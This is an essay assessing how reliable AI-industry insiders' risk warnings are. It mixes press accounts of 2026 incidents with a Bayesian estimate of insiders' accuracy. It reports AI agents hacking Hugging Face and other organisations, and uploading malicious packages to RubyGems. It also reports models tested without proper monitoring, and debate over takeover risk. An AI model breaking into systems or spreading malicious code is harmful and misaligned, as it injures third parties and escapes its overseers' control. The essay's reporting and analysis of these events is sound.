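The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* bases its case on the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their agents had also hacked other organisations. Researchers then found that OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a code library that much of the software industry uses, though OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that independent researchers found further incidents and accused the company of keeping quiet about them.

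In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) describes a New York Times investigation based partly on internal messages. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so that the models could be released on time, and they added no protections.

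In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) disputes the alarming reading of the attack. He argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He denies that this was "hacking", which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of a coordinated break-in. But his main point supports the two employees, who had complained about this kind of carelessness at OpenAI.

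The attack can confirm what the employees wrote about monitoring, but it gives no such support to larger claims. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to NPR. Nobody knows how to measure that distance, so the likelihood of a takeover remains in dispute.

Mowshowitz claims more broadly that people worried about AI have been "shockingly accurate" while their opponents keep being wrong about what AI can do. He gives no tally, and he chose both groups himself. People who are right about capabilities can also be wrong about harm. In 2019 OpenAI's staff correctly judged that GPT-2 wrote convincingly, but they were wrong about what people would do with it.

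Insiders also disagree with one another, so someone who had resolved to trust them would still have had to decide which ones. Lemoine and the Google executives who rejected his claim were all insiders. So were the staff who wrote Anthropic's risk report in August 2026, which METR later judged too mild.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects to the assumption that people who build a technology "surely" know best about it, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who wants many kinds of expertise to count. The objection is fair for forecasts about society, on which engineers have no special authority, but less fair as a complaint that Coxon was only a junior researcher. A junior researcher who runs a test may know more about the result than the chief executive does. It is unclear, though, how much Coxon saw. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious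 About Slowing Down*, asked him for harder evidence and noted that he had wrongly claimed nothing ever leaks from Anthropic.

### How the cases were chosen

Any count of these episodes relies on the ones people remember, which tend to be the dramatic ones. If an engineer correctly tells friends that the next model will be better at spreadsheets, nobody writes an article about it. Memory is also selective within a single episode. Far more people remember Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient than his largely correct claim that Google had better systems than it had released.

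The two OpenAI employees had warned their managers and not the public, and a reporter would have had little reason to ask for their emails if the attack had never happened. Private warnings that prove wrong are even harder to find than those that prove right. If 50 other employees wrote that spring about dangers that came to nothing, newspapers are unlikely to publish those messages. So a search that works backwards from a disaster will nearly always find someone who predicted it, which makes insiders look more far-sighted than they are.

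The preference for dramatic claims probably has the opposite effect, because extreme claims are more likely to be exaggerated. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how reliable AI employees are in general. They may be a better guide to the next claim that makes headlines, since journalists and readers will have selected it in much the same way.

People also misremember what was said. Jones describes a joint warning from May 2023 as a claim that unimaginable risks were "imminent", but the signatories gave no date. Serazio opens his article with a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and presents it as an earlier round of the same panic. But a request for a pause isn't a forecast, and it can be reasonable even if the feared event never happens. People now apply the phrase "too dangerous to release" to both GPT-2 and Mythos. The actual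 sentence about Mythos, quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was that the model's abilities "led us to decide not to make it generally available".

Later events also change how critics remember earlier ones. In April Marcus wrote that Anthropic had shown "admirable restraint" and that Mythos might wreak havoc even if it was unreliable. In June he correctly reminded readers that he had told them not to panic, and wrote that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". Anthropic had started selling a related model by then, and its earlier restraint now looked to him like part of a trick, though he had learned nothing new about what the April model could do.

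### Five confirmations in eight cases

Suppose someone ignored all this and simply counted. Of eight claims that outsiders have managed to settle, say, five were right. Treat each claim as a draw with the same unknown chance p of being right, and assume at the start that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After five successes and three failures, the probability of each value of p is proportional to

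p⁵ × (1 − p)³

If insiders were right in 5 of 8 cases, and we start from a uniform prior, the rate p at which they are right has a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4. Its mean is (5 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.6, and there is a 95% probability that p lies between about 0.30 and 0.86. So the true rate could easily be one in three or five in six. There is a 25% chance that insiders are wrong more often than they are right. Nobody has 80 comparable cases, but 50 successes in 80 would narrow the range to roughly 0.51 to 0.72.

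Unsettled claims make the mean even less certain. Four more open claims would lower it to 0.43 if all turned out to be wrong, or raise it to 0.71 if all turned out to be right. The open claims are unlikely to resemble the settled ones, because claims that outsiders can check easily, such as proofs, get settled first.

The formula also assumes that all eight claims are of one kind. In this history, the observations have held up much better than the forecasts. Suppose, to exaggerate the difference, that the five successes were all observations and the three failures all forecasts:

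| Claims counted | Right | Mean | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5 of 8 | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.86 |
| Observations only | 5 of 5 | 0.86 | 0.54 to 1.00 |
| Forecasts only | 0 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.60 |

A listener who used the 0.60 figure for both groups would be too doubtful about the next observation and much too trusting of the next forecast. Separate estimates are more relevant, but each depends on even fewer cases. Dividing the cases further by speaker or type of evidence would soon leave one in each group.

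It isn't clear what counts as a case. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts could be one claim, or each of the roughly 156 main results with a computer-checked proof could be a separate claim. Adding those 156 would bring the tally to 161 out of 164, or 98%, but wouldn't help show whether the newest models write cover stories. Cases that involve the same people or company also aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is wider than the formula gives.

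A good check makes the starting figure much less important. Suppose one listener gives a new claim a 30% chance and another gives it 86%, the two ends of the range for all eight cases. If the claim then passes an outside check with a likelihood ratio of 18, like the one in the opening example, the first listener should move to about 89% and the second to about 99%. Their disagreement would shrink from 56 percentage points to about 10.
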